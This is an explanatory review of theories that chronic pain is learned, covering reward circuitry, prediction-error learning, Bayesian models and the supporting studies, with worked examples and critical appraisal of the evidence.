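# Chronic pain as a learned state: reward circuits, prediction and the transition from acute to chronic pain

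## Acute pain, chronic pain and the brain's learning circuit

Chronic pain is pain that lasts or recurs for more than three months. About 20% of people worldwide have it, according to *Definitions of Chronic Pain Syndromes* by the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP). Pain often warns of an injury or illness and stops once the cause heals, but sometimes it continues. With back pain, for example, some people recover within weeks, while others still hurt years later with no injury that explains it.

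One family of theories holds that such lasting pain is learned. In these theories, the brain forms expectations and habits while the injury is present, partly through the circuits that learn from reward and punishment, and these keep the pain going after the tissue has healed. Rival theories attribute the pain to other causes, such as continuing damage or spinal neurons that have become over-responsive (spinal sensitization). Comparing the theories requires some terms from pain medicine, a little anatomy and two short formulas.

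### Nociception and pain

Nociception is the nervous system's detection and signalling of actual or potential tissue damage. Pain is an experience, and either can occur without the other. *Nociception versus Pain*, a teaching page from the University of California, San Francisco, gives an example of each case. During surgery under general anaesthesia, nociception from the surgeon's cut can raise the patient's heart rate and blood pressure even though the patient feels nothing. Some people who have had a stroke feel pain that nociception does not account for.

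IASP's definition of pain allows for this. It calls pain "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that either accompanies actual or potential tissue damage or resembles the experience that does. The wording dates from 2020, when an IASP task force replaced a definition from 1979, as Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *The Revised IASP definition of pain*, recount. The old definition covered experiences that people "described in terms of such damage", which seemed to leave out infants, animals and anyone else unable to describe what they feel. A note to the old definition also put most pain without tissue damage down to "psychological reasons". Critics called that outdated, and the new notes drop it. So a person who hurts with no detectable injury is in pain in the full sense, and to call such pain learned is not to call it imaginary. (One of the new notes states that people learn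 the concept of pain through life experience. That concerns how people come to understand what pain is, and lends no support to the idea that a lasting pain is itself learned.)

Brain scans cannot yet show whether a person is in pain. Several regions respond in most studies of painful stimulation, including the thalamus, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. But Zhang, Gewandter and Geha (2022), in *Brain Imaging Biomarkers for Chronic Pain*, point out that the same regions respond to any striking touch or sight, and that strong sensory stimulation activates them even in people born unable to feel pain. Human research on chronic pain therefore still depends on what people report.

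### Acute, subacute and chronic

"Acute" and "chronic" describe how long pain has lasted, not how severe it is. The three-month threshold for chronic pain is fairly settled, but the boundaries of the earlier stages are less so. *The establishment, maintenance, and adaptation of high- and low-impact chronic pain* gives the usual span of acute pain as onset to three months, whereas IASP's patient page *Acute Pain* allows up to six months, which overlaps with IASP's own definition of chronic pain.

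Doctors have traditionally called back pain acute for the first six weeks, subacute from six to twelve weeks, and chronic after that. *Recent clinical practice guidelines for the management of low back pain* found that guidelines end the acute stage anywhere from four to twelve weeks, and one American guideline has dropped the subacute stage. Here, subacute back pain means pain that has lasted some weeks but does not yet count as chronic, with the exact limits defined by each study.

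IASP also classifies chronic pain by cause. Pain from a tumour, a damaged nerve or an inflamed joint has its own category. The remaining category, chronic primary pain, covers pain that lasts more than three months, comes with emotional distress or interferes with daily life, and is not better explained by another chronic pain diagnosis. It includes back pain without a specific cause, and it is where learning theories have the most to explain. A doctor can diagnose chronic primary pain without knowing what keeps the pain going.

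### How often back pain becomes chronic

Chronification is the transition from acute or subacute pain to chronic pain. Three recent cohort studies measured how often it happens. Stevans, Delitto and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Factors Associated With Transition From Acute to Chronic Low Back Pain*, followed patients from 77 American primary care practices and received six-month responses from 5,233. Burke, Fillipo and colleagues (2025), in *Transition from acute to chronic low back pain in a community-based cohort*, recruited outside the clinic and followed 118 people to three months. *Impact of different acute low back pain definitions on the predictors* (2025) examined how much the results depend on who counts as an acute case, using a cohort from Quebec.

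| Study | Who counted as an acute case | Share with chronic pain later |
|---|---|---|
| Stevans and colleagues | anyone who did not meet the definition of chronic back pain | 32% at six months |
| Burke and colleagues | pain for under four weeks, after 30 days without back pain | 32% at three months |
| Quebec cohort | anyone who did not meet the definition of chronic back pain | 36% at six months |
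| Quebec cohort | pain for under three months | 44% at six months |
| Quebec cohort | pain for under three months, after at least three months without pain | 46% at six months |

A third is a reasonable working figure for the share of patients whose acute pain becomes chronic, with recent estimates running from 32% to 46%. Older estimates vary more. Stevans and colleagues cite a review of primary care studies that ranged from 2% to 48%, with a median of 26%, and a single cohort of 605 patients in which the share ranged from 9% to 35% depending only on the definition of chronic pain. Their own estimate of 32% may be somewhat high, because 45% of the 9,547 patients they enrolled did not answer the six-month survey, and a screening questionnaire at the start had more often rated these patients low-risk. Chronic pain developed in 19% of low-risk patients, compared with 33% of medium-risk and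 49% of high-risk patients.

Once pain becomes chronic, it tends to persist. In Burke and colleagues' study, 31 people whose pain had become chronic by three months answered again at six months, and 25 of them still had chronic pain.

Calling the change from acute to chronic pain a "transition" simplifies it to a single step. Pfeiffer, Luomajoki and colleagues (2024), in *The course of acute low back pain*, tracked 176 people for a year from the first weeks of a new episode and grouped their pain ratings into typical courses. In the largest group, 54%, mild to moderate pain fell quickly and then gradually returned. Another 33% had steady moderate pain, and only 6% followed a course of slow recovery. Someone whose pain comes and goes may be classified as chronic or not depending on the month in which a researcher asks. Any brain measure that "predicts chronification" is predicting that classification.

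Other kinds of pain also become chronic. *Sex differences in the transition to chronic pain* reports that 20% to 70% of people develop chronic pain after an acute injury, operation or illness. Six months after knee replacement, for example, 16% of patients had pain at rest and 32% had pain when they moved.

### The accumbens, the medial prefrontal cortex and dopamine

Two brain regions recur throughout the research on learned pain. The nucleus accumbens (or accumbens) is the lower front part of the striatum, a structure deep in each half of the brain. The medial prefrontal cortex is the inner surface of the frontal lobe, where the brain's two halves face each other. Its connections to the accumbens form the main corticostriatal (cortex-to-striatum) circuit discussed here.

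Zhang and colleagues describe the nucleus accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex as the network that represents the value of nearly every kind of reward on one common scale, and the accumbens as the link between motivation and movement. Pain belongs in this network because it requires a choice. Someone with a hand on a hot stove or an ache in the belly has to pull away, look for help or carry on. Nociceptive signals travel up the spinal cord and reach the circuit by several routes, including through the thalamus and through the amygdala, which is central to learning about threats. In Zhang and colleagues' simple model, the amygdala and hippocampus form memories of the painful event and pass information to the accumbens and medial prefrontal cortex, which guide what the person does next. They add that this anatomy does not establish the source of chronic pain. Injured tissue may keep sending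 signals, the brain may amplify ordinary signals, or both may happen.

The medial prefrontal cortex is also the main cortical source of input to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that can damp nociceptive signals in the spinal cord. Ong, Stohler and Herr (2018) therefore suggest in *Role of the Prefrontal Cortex in Pain Processing* that it may both relieve pain through the brainstem and promote chronification through the accumbens. A rise or fall in its activity is hard to interpret without knowing which of its connections has changed.

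Dopamine is a chemical messenger that midbrain neurons release into the accumbens and the prefrontal cortex. In the standard account, these neurons fire more when an outcome is better than expected and less when it is worse, which makes dopamine a plausible teaching signal. *Contemporary evidence for central nervous system mechanisms underlying chronic pain perception* (Willgens, 2026), a scoping review of recent work, includes several reviews that link chronic pain to weakened dopamine signalling. Weak signalling could disturb learning, but it could equally be a result of living in pain.

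Most human evidence about the circuit comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity. Functional connectivity is the correlation over time between the signals from two regions. If the signals from the accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex rise and fall together over several minutes, the two regions have high functional connectivity.

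A correlation between two brain regions does not show which one drives the other, whether a third region drives both, or whether nerve fibres connect them directly. Head movement or breathing can also produce a correlation. If connectivity differs between patients and healthy people, the pain may have caused the difference. Scanning people before their pain becomes chronic helps establish which came first, but connectivity that predicts chronic pain may not cause it.

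### Learning from prediction errors

A prediction error is the difference between what someone expected and what happened. *Forward and reverse engineering the pain system* (2025), a review of mathematical models of pain, describes it as the central teaching signal in models of reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can change its behaviour to gain more reward or less punishment over time. The simplest version of the rule is

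V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the value a person expects from an event or action, r is the outcome that follows, and r − V is the prediction error. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the error that is added to V to form the new expectation.

Suppose bending forward has never hurt, so V starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. Then a strain makes each bend painful, with an outcome of −10.

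| Bend | Expected value before | Prediction error | Expected value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −10 − 0 = −10 | 0 + 0.5 × (−10) = −5 |
| 2 | −5 | −10 − (−5) = −5 | −5 + 0.5 × (−5) = −7.5 |
| 3 | −7.5 | −10 − (−7.5) = −2.5 | −7.5 + 0.5 × (−2.5) = −8.75 |

The errors shrink as the expectation approaches the actual outcome. If the back then heals and the fourth bend is painless, the outcome is 0, the error is +8.75, and the expected value V rises halfway to zero, to −4.375. If the person never bends again, there is no outcome to learn from and V stays at −8.75.

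The rule applies to both Pavlovian and instrumental learning. In Pavlovian learning, a cue comes to predict an outcome whatever the learner does. For example, someone who felt pain when lifting a heavy box can tense up at the sight of another. In instrumental learning, the consequences of an action make the learner more or less likely to repeat it.

Negative reinforcement is instrumental learning in which an action becomes more likely because it ends or prevents something unpleasant. "Negative" refers to the removal, not to punishment. For example, a person whose back pain eases when they lie down becomes more likely to lie down the next time it hurts.

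Extinction is the weakening of a learned response when the expected outcome stops occurring. For example, someone who fears bending should become less afraid after bending repeatedly without pain. In conditioning experiments, the old response often returns after a delay or in a new setting, which suggests that extinction usually adds a new memory and leaves the old one in place.

### Bayes' rule

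The prediction-error rule adjusts a value. A second set of theories concerns beliefs about something a person cannot observe directly, such as whether a disc or muscle has healed. Bayes' rule states how far new evidence should shift such a belief. The probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The probability of the hypothesis given the evidence is its probability before the evidence arrived (the prior), multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and divided by how likely the evidence was overall.

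Suppose a bend is painless 20% of the time with an injured back and 80% of the time with a healed one. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that their back is still injured, and then bends without pain, should lower that estimate to 20%. Someone who starts at 90% should lower it only to about 69%. Both reason correctly from the same evidence, but the second person still believes the back is injured.

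In this framework, a belief state is an agent's current set of probabilities for whatever it cannot observe, here "injured" and "healed". Precision is the confidence attached to a prior or a signal, and it determines how much weight each one gets when the two are combined. A very precise prior barely changes when a vague signal contradicts it. Models of this kind have had some success in explaining placebo effects, in which expecting relief reduces pain, and their opposite, nocebo effects.

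### Four tests of a learned pain state

There is no agreed standard for calling a pain state learned, and authors use the word loosely. This report uses its own four tests, given below.

1. Experience produced the state. A feature of the brain that was there before the injury fails this test, even if it makes some people quicker to learn.
2. An update driven by outcomes or predictions carried the change. A spinal neuron that becomes more excitable simply because intense signals bombard it has changed with experience, but no expectation played any part.
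3. The state outlasts the input that started it. This is hard to prove in people, because an examination that finds no source of nociception may have missed one.
4. Contrary experience can reverse the state, as painless bending should reverse a learned expectation of pain.

One or two of these features are not enough to make pain learned. If an accident damages a nerve and the nerve then fires on its own, an event in the person's life produced the pain and the pain outlasts the event, yet nobody would call it learned. Outcomes do not update this pain and experience does not reverse it, so evidence on those two points should count for most. Improvement during treatment is not enough to show reversal by experience, because pain that comes and goes will often improve anyway. Showing reversal requires a comparison group and some sign that the new experience caused the improvement.

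## The view that chronic pain is an emotional memory

The theory that chronic pain is an emotional memory comes largely from A. Vania Apkarian's laboratory at Northwestern University in Chicago. Apkarian developed it with Marwan Baliki and other colleagues there, and with the neuroscientist Howard Fields. In their view, an injury starts the pain, the brain's reward and emotion circuits form a memory of it, and the memory then fails to extinguish.

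Apkarian's *Pain perception in relation to emotional learning* (2008) defines chronic pain as "a persistence of the memory of pain" or an inability to extinguish that memory. On this view, signals from the injured tissue help start the memory but need not explain why the pain continues. *Chronic pain* (2014), a later statement of the theory, concludes that treatments may relieve more of patients' suffering if they act on the brain. Other researchers use "memory" more broadly. Sandkuhler and Lee (2013) describe memory traces of pain as changes in particular sets of synapses, the junctions between neurons. Such changes need not involve the reward circuit or any expectation.

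The idea that pain is linked to emotion circuits predates the theory that chronic pain is an emotional memory. Paul MacLean tied the expression of pain to the "limbic brain" in 1955, according to *Nociception, pain, negative moods and behavior selection* (Baliki and Apkarian, 2015). Baliki and Apkarian list the main parts of the limbic brain as the amygdala, the hippocampus, the lower striatum (which includes the accumbens) and the medial prefrontal cortex.

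Apkarian's version of this view grew out of a 2006 study in which his laboratory asked people with chronic back pain to rate their pain continuously during a brain scan. *Pain and the brain* (Apkarian, Hashmi and Baliki, 2010) reports that the medial prefrontal cortex was active when back pain was high, which studies of brief painful stimuli had not led the researchers to expect. The insula, which usually responds to such stimuli, was active only briefly, while the pain was increasing. The researchers interpreted the brief insula activity as a nociceptive signal from the body and the sustained prefrontal activity as the suffering that followed.

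### From injury to lasting memory

Apkarian, Hashmi and Baliki set out a model of how this might come about, and Apkarian, Baliki and Farmer (2013), in *Predicting transition to chronic pain*, developed it further. It has four steps:

1. Signals from the injury reach the accumbens, amygdala and hippocampus. Changes in the injured tissue and the spinal cord may amplify them on the way.
2. Pain acts as an aversive teaching signal: it is an unpleasant event that changes what the person does in future. The person learns to avoid actions and places associated with harm, and relief acts as negative reinforcement.
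3. The accumbens, amygdala and hippocampus send learning signals to the rest of the cortex, where connections change and lasting memories form.
4. Activity related to the pain moves away from the regions that respond to painful stimuli and towards regions involved in emotion and motivation.

In this model, the pain itself is the teaching signal, and the nucleus accumbens is one of several regions that pass the pain's effects on to the cortex.

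In conditioning experiments, a single painful shock can leave an association that lasts for weeks or months, and extinguishing it takes repeated encounters with the same cue without pain. But someone whose back hurts all day never climbs the stairs, sits at the desk or lies in bed without pain. Apkarian, Hashmi and Baliki therefore describe chronic pain as continuous learning with little opportunity to forget. They suggest that much of the suffering comes from a conflict between what patients know (the desk is not hurting them) and the associations that keep forming anyway.

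This explains why the associations last as long as the pain, but not why the pain lasts. A patient could lose the association between desk and pain and still have equally bad back pain. The theory also has to explain how the learned associations sustain the pain, and Apkarian's group has proposed two mechanisms. In the 2010 model, changes in the limbic brain and prefrontal cortex make neurons in the spinal cord more sensitive through descending pathways. In 2015 Baliki and Apkarian added a threshold for pain within the reward circuit.

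### Pain as a failure of avoidance

The threshold is part of a larger proposal, in which Baliki and Apkarian redefine nociception, acute pain and chronic pain by the role each plays in selecting behaviour, including unconscious and involuntary actions.

On this view, nociception goes on all the time, mostly without pain. It makes people shift in a chair before they feel sore and stops them from bending a finger too far. People who have lost their nociceptive nerve fibres to leprosy can severely damage their feet by walking a mile. People feel acute pain when this protection has failed or is about to fail. In this account, nociception is the warning, a role usually given to pain, and by the time pain arrives the task is to limit the injury and let it heal.

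If nociception is continuous, something has to determine when it becomes conscious pain. Baliki and Apkarian place a threshold in the loop between the accumbens and the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. Past experience, expectations and current motives can raise or lower it. Suppose a stiff back produces a signal of strength 4. With a threshold of 6, the person changes position without feeling pain. If learning has lowered the threshold to 3, the same signal hurts. Baliki and Apkarian define chronic pain as a lasting reduction in this threshold.

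Baliki and Apkarian describe a brain in this condition as "addicted to pain", by which they mean that learning has altered the circuit in a way similar to addiction, not that patients want pain. Apkarian, Baliki and Farmer acknowledge that they assume this parallel because both conditions involve the same circuit. This is weak support, because the circuit takes part in almost all motivated behaviour.

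Baliki and Apkarian's most striking evidence for a threshold for conscious pain is a single patient, Henry Molaison (H.M.). Surgery for epilepsy had removed his amygdala and part of his hippocampus on both sides of the brain. Thirty years later, researchers applied intense heat to his forearms and chest, and he never reported pain. Yet he had no obvious injuries of the kind that people without nociceptive fibres suffer. Baliki and Apkarian conclude that his nociception still protected him, while the surgery had raised the threshold for conscious pain. The case fits their account well, but the surgery removed several structures at once, and they acknowledge that other data on brain lesions and pain are scant. They also acknowledge that scans of people in acute pain show surprisingly little consistent limbic activity, which is awkward for a theory that the limbic brain determines whether any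 pain becomes conscious.

Baliki and Apkarian divide the path to chronic pain into four phases: predisposition, injury, transition and maintenance, with learning in the last two. They think that inherited and developmental differences in the limbic brain largely determine who is at risk, so learning is only part of their explanation.

The threshold also gives the body a larger role in the theory. In the 2008 definition, the memory could persist without further signals from the tissue, but in the 2015 version the pain still needs some input, which the lowered threshold lets through. Baliki and Apkarian can therefore explain why blocking nociceptive nerves can temporarily abolish chronic pain. The change also leads them to ask whether the nerve signals that continue in chronic pain patients would hurt a healthy person, which matters a great deal for their case. If they would, a learned threshold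 is unnecessary. Otherwise, something in the patients' nervous systems is amplifying the signals, though that could be the spinal cord rather than the accumbens.

### The accumbens when painful heat stops

In 2010, Baliki, Geha, Fields and Apkarian published in *Neuron* the first direct evidence that the accumbens behaves differently in chronic pain. They scanned healthy volunteers and people with chronic back pain while applying painful heat to the skin. The strength, length and spacing of the heat varied, so the participants could not predict it.

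According to Medical Xpress' *Hurts so good* (2010), the volunteers and the back pain patients felt the heat in much the same way and had nearly identical brain responses to it, except in the accumbens. When the heat stopped, accumbens activity in the volunteers predicted the reward of relief, but the response in the patients went in the opposite direction. Apkarian, Hashmi and Baliki add that this difference separated the two groups with more than 90% accuracy. Accumbens activity also correlated mainly with the insula in the volunteers and with the medial prefrontal cortex in the patients, and this second correlation was stronger in patients with worse back pain.

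Apkarian interpreted the accumbens response "as if the patients were disappointed that the painful stimulus was discontinued". A second experiment, with other patients, suggested a possible reason. These patients' back pain eased whenever the heat became painful. They noticed this only when the researchers told them to attend to their backs, and it surprised them.

Apkarian saw signs of a "dysfunctional" learning process in these results, but the second experiment points to a simpler explanation. If the heat relieved the back pain, its end was a loss, and the response accurately marked it as one. A healthy learning system should respond the same way in anyone with back pain. The study shows that being in pain changes the value of other pains. It does not show that altered learning produced the pain, because the patients already had chronic pain when the researchers scanned them. Outlook might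 also contribute. Baliki and Apkarian cite a study in which pessimistic people had a similar response in the same region when they anticipated relief.

Later research has not settled the matter. Becerra, Navratilova and colleagues (2013), in *Analogous responses in the nucleus accumbens and cingulate cortex to pain onset*, applied painful heat to people and rats and recorded a negative accumbens response when it began, whereas the 2010 study found a positive one. The review *Emotional and Motivational Pain Processing* describes research on reward in chronic pain patients as still scarce, but it reports a weaker midbrain response in patients anticipating pain or relief, which is broadly consistent with the 2010 result.

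### The shift from sensory to emotional regions

A second study from the laboratory, *Shape shifting pain* (Hashmi, Baliki and colleagues, 2013), followed people as their pain became chronic. It first compared 94 people whose back pain had started about nine weeks earlier, after at least a year without any, with 59 people who had lived with back pain for more than ten years. Each person spent ten minutes in the scanner rating the rise and fall of their own pain with a finger device, and the researchers looked for brain regions where activity followed the ratings. As a control, each person also rated the length of a bar on a screen that grew and shrank exactly as their pain ratings had.

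The ratings correlated with activity in the insula, thalamus and anterior cingulate cortex in the group with recent pain, and with activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and amygdala in the chronic group. Hashmi and colleagues compared these patterns with three maps from Neurosynth, a tool that pools hundreds of published studies to show which brain regions are associated with a given word. The table gives the share of each map that each group's activity covered.

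| Neurosynth map | Recent back pain | Chronic back pain |
|---|---|---|
| "Pain" (mostly studies of acute pain) | 62% | 35% |
| "Emotion" | 11% | 51% |
| "Reward" | 39% | 57% |

With a stricter cut-off for what belonged on each map, the groups then covered nearly the same share of the reward map (31% and 33%), but the chronic group still covered far more of the emotion map.

The chronic group was on average almost seven years older and in somewhat more pain. The researchers corrected for both, but the groups may have differed in other ways. They also scanned 39 of the people with recent pain four times over a year, which let them compare the same people over time. Twenty of them still had persistent pain at the end, which the study defined as a fall in pain of less than 20%. At the first scan, 16 of these 20 had activity that matched the pain map better than the emotion map. By the fourth,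 13 of the 20 matched the emotion map better. Their average pain had barely changed, from 58 to 54 on a 100-point scale.

In the 19 patients who recovered, activity faded from all three maps. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method can only find activity that follows changes in pain, and by the end of the year these patients' pain hardly fluctuated. The researchers also used a lenient statistical threshold for the activity maps from each of the four visits and did not correct for testing thousands of points in the brain.

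### Other explanations for the shift

The theory predicts a shift from sensory to emotional regions, but other effects of a year of pain could also explain it. Depression is an obvious candidate, since it often accompanies chronic pain and involves the same regions. Hashmi and colleagues expected the shift to depend on worsening mood, but found that it did not. Depression scores in the persistent group averaged 6.5 at the start and 6.1 at the end, and correcting for depression made no difference to the comparison between recent and chronic pain. This is good evidence against depression as the explanation, although the study excluded anyone with more than mild to moderate depression. The evidence against anxiety is weaker, because the researchers measured negative feelings in general rather than anxiety itself.

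The stable scores also make it harder to call the pain more emotional. The patients filled in a questionnaire that scores sensory descriptions of pain separately from emotional ones, and the persistent group's emotional score hardly moved (3.1 to 3.2). If the pain had become a heightened emotional state, we would expect patients to describe it that way. Hashmi and colleagues argue that the amygdala responds to anything important or uncertain and that the medial prefrontal cortex uses memories to give sensations meaning, so neither region is specific to fear or sadness. On this reading, the pain has acquired meaning through learning, even if patients describe it in the same words. That may be right, but the scans cannot establish it. As Hashmi and colleagues themselves caution, most brain regions take part in many mental processes, so activity in a region is weak evidence for any one of them.

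Attention could also explain part of the result. The bar task addresses the simplest version of this objection. Both tasks involved watching a screen, judging a magnitude and moving a finger, yet in the chronic group the medial prefrontal cortex responded more to pain than to the bar. But the bar task does not control for how people attend to the pain itself. A person with a new pain may concentrate on where it is and how sharp it feels, and a year later think more about what it will prevent them from doing. Apkarian's group had earlier described the difference between acute and chronic pain partly as a shift of attention away from the pain's sensory qualities. That shift could result from learning, or it could simply be how people respond to a familiar problem.

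The effects of long-lasting pain are harder to separate from those of learning. The shift does not take a decade, since repeated scans showed that the persistent group resembled the chronic group after about a year. But the scans cannot show whether the shift helps to maintain the pain, as Hashmi and colleagues argue, or results from it. Among the 20 people with persistent pain, those with stronger connectivity between the accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex at the first scan later shifted further towards the emotion map (a correlation of 0.52), and the researchers infer that this circuit drives the reorganization. The correlation is moderate and the group is small. Most of these patients had also taken part in the laboratory's 2012 study linking the same connectivity to later pain, so the two studies are not independent evidence. The researchers also did not measure prediction errors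 or test whether painless experience could reverse the shift.

Knee osteoarthritis is a useful comparison because the joint is visibly damaged and replacing it often ends the pain. Hashmi and colleagues write that brain activity in knee osteoarthritis closely resembles activity in chronic back pain. If so, the emotional pattern can develop while the damaged joint is still causing pain, and finding it in someone with back pain does not show that the pain has outlasted its cause. But Apkarian, Hashmi and Baliki had earlier reported that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex distinguished chronic back pain from osteoarthritis and two other chronic pain conditions with more than 90% accuracy, and that no region was active in all four. If that is right, the pattern is not a general mark of chronic pain.

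Baliki and Apkarian's model fits either result because they expect the balance between body and brain to vary by condition, with the body contributing more in osteoarthritis and the brain more in fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain. This is medically reasonable, but it means that a doctor who sees the emotional pattern on a scan cannot tell from that alone whether the patient's pain is a memory or a response to continuing damage.

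## The view that chronic pain is a prediction that evidence no longer corrects

The emotional-memory theory needs a further mechanism to explain how learned associations produce pain. Predictive processing, a family of theories about perception in general, offers a more direct explanation. On these theories, the brain infers the state of the body from incoming signals and from expectations formed by past experience, and the person feels the result of that inference. An expectation of pain is therefore part of what produces pain. When the signals are vague, a strong enough expectation could keep a back hurting after it has healed.

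### Pain as an inference about the body

Hechler, Endres and Thorwart (2016), in *Why Harmless Sensations Might Hurt in Individuals with Chronic Pain*, applied this idea to chronic pain. Their example is Sarah, a 13-year-old who has had abdominal pain for over a year, since a severe inflammation. When she runs for the school bus, she feels mild stitches and breathlessness. Most people would attribute these sensations to running. Hechler and colleagues propose that Sarah's brain infers that pain is the most likely cause, and that she then actually feels pain. They describe this inference with Bayes' rule, where pain is the hypothesis and the sensation is the evidence.

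Sarah's prior, P(pain), may be high because of conditioning, painful experiences in infancy or her parents' anxious reactions. P(sensation | pain) may be high because she has learned that ordinary sensations accompany pain. The result of each inference also becomes the prior for the next, so pain inferred this morning makes pain more likely this afternoon.

Prediction errors ought to break the cycle. If Sarah expects her stomach to rumble strongly and it doesn't, she could conclude that she is not in pain after all. Hechler and colleagues suggest two reasons why she doesn't. She may rub or tense her stomach until the sensations match the prediction, which theorists call active inference, or she may start to worry, which draws her attention away from the sensations. (Expectations also affect what people avoid. In simulations in *Homeostasis after injury* (2026), an agent that overestimates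 its injury becomes over-protective.)

Hechler and colleagues acknowledged that evidence for active inference in chronic pain was scarce. They cited a study as evidence of heightened expectations, in which people with fibromyalgia had larger brain responses while waiting for painful laser heat than people with osteoarthritis or no pain. But people who hurt more have good reason to expect more pain, so the larger responses could reflect accurate expectations rather than faulty inference.

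Warm and cool stimuli that are harmless alone can produce a burning sensation when applied side by side. *Thermosensory predictive coding underpins an illusion of pain* (2025) links this illusion to learned expectations about temperature. The study tested 267 healthy people, who had to keep relearning which tone came before warmth and which before cold. Because the illusion occurs in healthy people, it shows that pain from harmless input does not require a history of chronic pain.

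### How much an expectation counts

Bayes' rule as Hechler and colleagues use it treats pain as either present or absent. For the intensity of pain, modellers weight the expectation and the signal by their precision:

felt pain = expected pain + K × (signal − expected pain)

K = precision of signal / (precision of signal + precision of expectation)

Suppose a person expects pain of 7 out of 10 and the signal from the body corresponds to 2. If the two are equally precise, K is 0.5 and the person feels pain of 4.5. If the expectation is four times as precise as the signal, K is 0.2 and the pain is 6. The formula looks like the prediction-error rule for learning, but it sets what the person feels now, whereas the learning rule changes what they expect next time.

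Lersch, Frickmann and colleagues (2023), in *Analgesia for the Bayesian Brain*, offer anaesthetists a simplified version of this formula. In their account, a nerve block brings K close to zero, so nociceptive signals have little effect. They also argue that repeatedly feeling less pain than expected should gradually lower the expectation. If the theory is right, this doesn't happen in chronic pain.

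Some experimental evidence supports treating the precision of an expectation as separate from the level of pain expected. *Controllability changes pain perception by increasing the precision of expectations* (2025) compared painful stimuli that people could control with stimuli they could only predict. A cue perfectly predicted the intensity in both conditions, but pain ratings varied less when people had control. A model in which control made expectations more precise explained this better than one in which control changed the expected intensity.

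### A simulated chronic pain patient

Eckert, Pabst and Endres (2022), in *A Bayesian model for chronic pain*, turned Hechler and colleagues' proposal into a simulation. They used a hidden Markov model, a standard tool for tracking something that changes over time and can't be observed directly. At each of 20 time steps, the body is in one of two hidden states, pain or no pain, and usually sends one of two signals, noxious or harmless. The simulated observer receives only the signals, calculates the probability of each state, and experiences whichever state is more probable.

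The simulation compares a healthy observer with a chronic one. Both calculate in the same way and differ only in their settings:

| Setting | Healthy observer | Chronic observer |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of pain | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a noxious signal when in pain | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a noxious signal when not in pain | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Transitions between steps | pain gives way to no pain with probability 0.7 | no pain gives way to pain with probability 0.7 |

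(The chances of a noxious signal without pain are the ones that Eckert and colleagues use when they simulate therapy.)

Leaving the transitions aside for a moment, suppose each observer receives one harmless signal. The healthy observer's probability of pain falls from 0.2 to about 0.05:

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 0.05

The chronic observer's does not move:

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9

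The chronic observer applies Bayes' rule correctly. Harmless signals arrive 40% of the time in either state, so they don't help to tell which state the body is in. Swapping the settings shows how much each one contributes.

| Prior | Signals | After one harmless signal | After one noxious signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | informative | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | informative | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | uninformative | 0.2 | 0.2 |
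| 0.9 | uninformative | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A high prior does not last if the signals are informative. Three harmless signals in a row lower it from 0.9 to 0.09. Uninformative signals don't create pain on their own, because they leave the observer's belief unchanged. Persistent pain in the simulated patient therefore requires both a high prior and signals that are almost completely uninformative. If harmless signals arrived 50% of the time without pain and 40% of the time with it, ten in a row would be enough to lower the prior from 0.9 to below 0.5.

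### How the simulated observer learns

Eckert and colleagues also let the observers learn. Each probability has a pseudocount, which is the number of past observations it is treated as being based on. The chronic observer's prior of 0.9 has a pseudocount of 100, as if 90 of 100 earlier observations had been painful. Its signal probabilities have a pseudocount of only 20, so new evidence should change them more easily. The model updates its counts after each series of 20 steps, which Eckert and colleagues compare to memory consolidation during sleep.

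But the observer never sees the true state, so it assigns each signal to pain or no pain in proportion to the probability it gives each state. In a simplified calculation, again without transitions, the chronic observer starts with a record of 20 signals for each state, 8 of them harmless, and then receives 20 harmless signals in a row. Since it puts the probability of pain at 0.9, it assigns 18 of them to pain and 2 to no pain. Its record for pain now has 26 harmless signals out of 38 (68%), and its record for no pain has 10 out of 22 (45%). The next harmless signal therefore raises the probability of pain from 0.90 to 0.93.

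The observer has learned from painless experience that harmless sensations are a sign of pain. Eckert and colleagues see this as a possible explanation for allodynia, in which a light touch or another harmless stimulus hurts. It also shows how each series that should have weakened the belief can make it more rigid.

The two main simulations each had 40 rounds of learning. In the first, both observers received noxious signals at steps 1 to 5 and harmless ones at steps 12 to 18. The healthy observer's probability of pain rose during the noxious signals and dropped sharply during the harmless ones, whereas the chronic observer's began near its maximum and hardly moved. In the second, the signals were either all noxious or all harmless for the full 20 steps. The healthy observer's inferences followed the signals in both cases, but the chronic observer inferred pain throughout, even when the signals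 were harmless.

### Why treatment might not last

The transition probabilities give the model a second way to resist evidence. Let a be the chance that pain continues from one step to the next, and b the chance that pain begins after a step without it. With no new evidence, a probability of pain p stays the same when

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b

For p = 0.7, many pairs of a and b satisfy this equation, including 0.7 and 0.7, 0.85 and 0.35, and 0.97 and 0.07. These pairs form a line that Eckert and colleagues call a null space, a term they borrow from linear algebra. A change in beliefs that moves a patient along this line does not alter the long-run probability of pain. For example, therapy might convince someone that a pain-free spell is less likely to end (b falls from 0.7 to 0.35), while a bad week convinces them that pain lasts longer once it starts (a rises from 0.7 to 0.85). Despite both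 changes, they still drift back to a 70% probability of pain.

In the simulation, Eckert and colleagues set the starting probability of pain at random, and it returned to about 0.7 within two steps. They gave two simulated patients ten sessions of exposure therapy over 50 steps, with each session consisting of a single harmless signal. The probability of pain dipped slightly and went back towards 0.7 in the patient with uninformative signals, but it fell faster and stayed low for longer in the patient with informative signals. They conclude that some patients may need to relearn what different sensations mean before exposure can help them.

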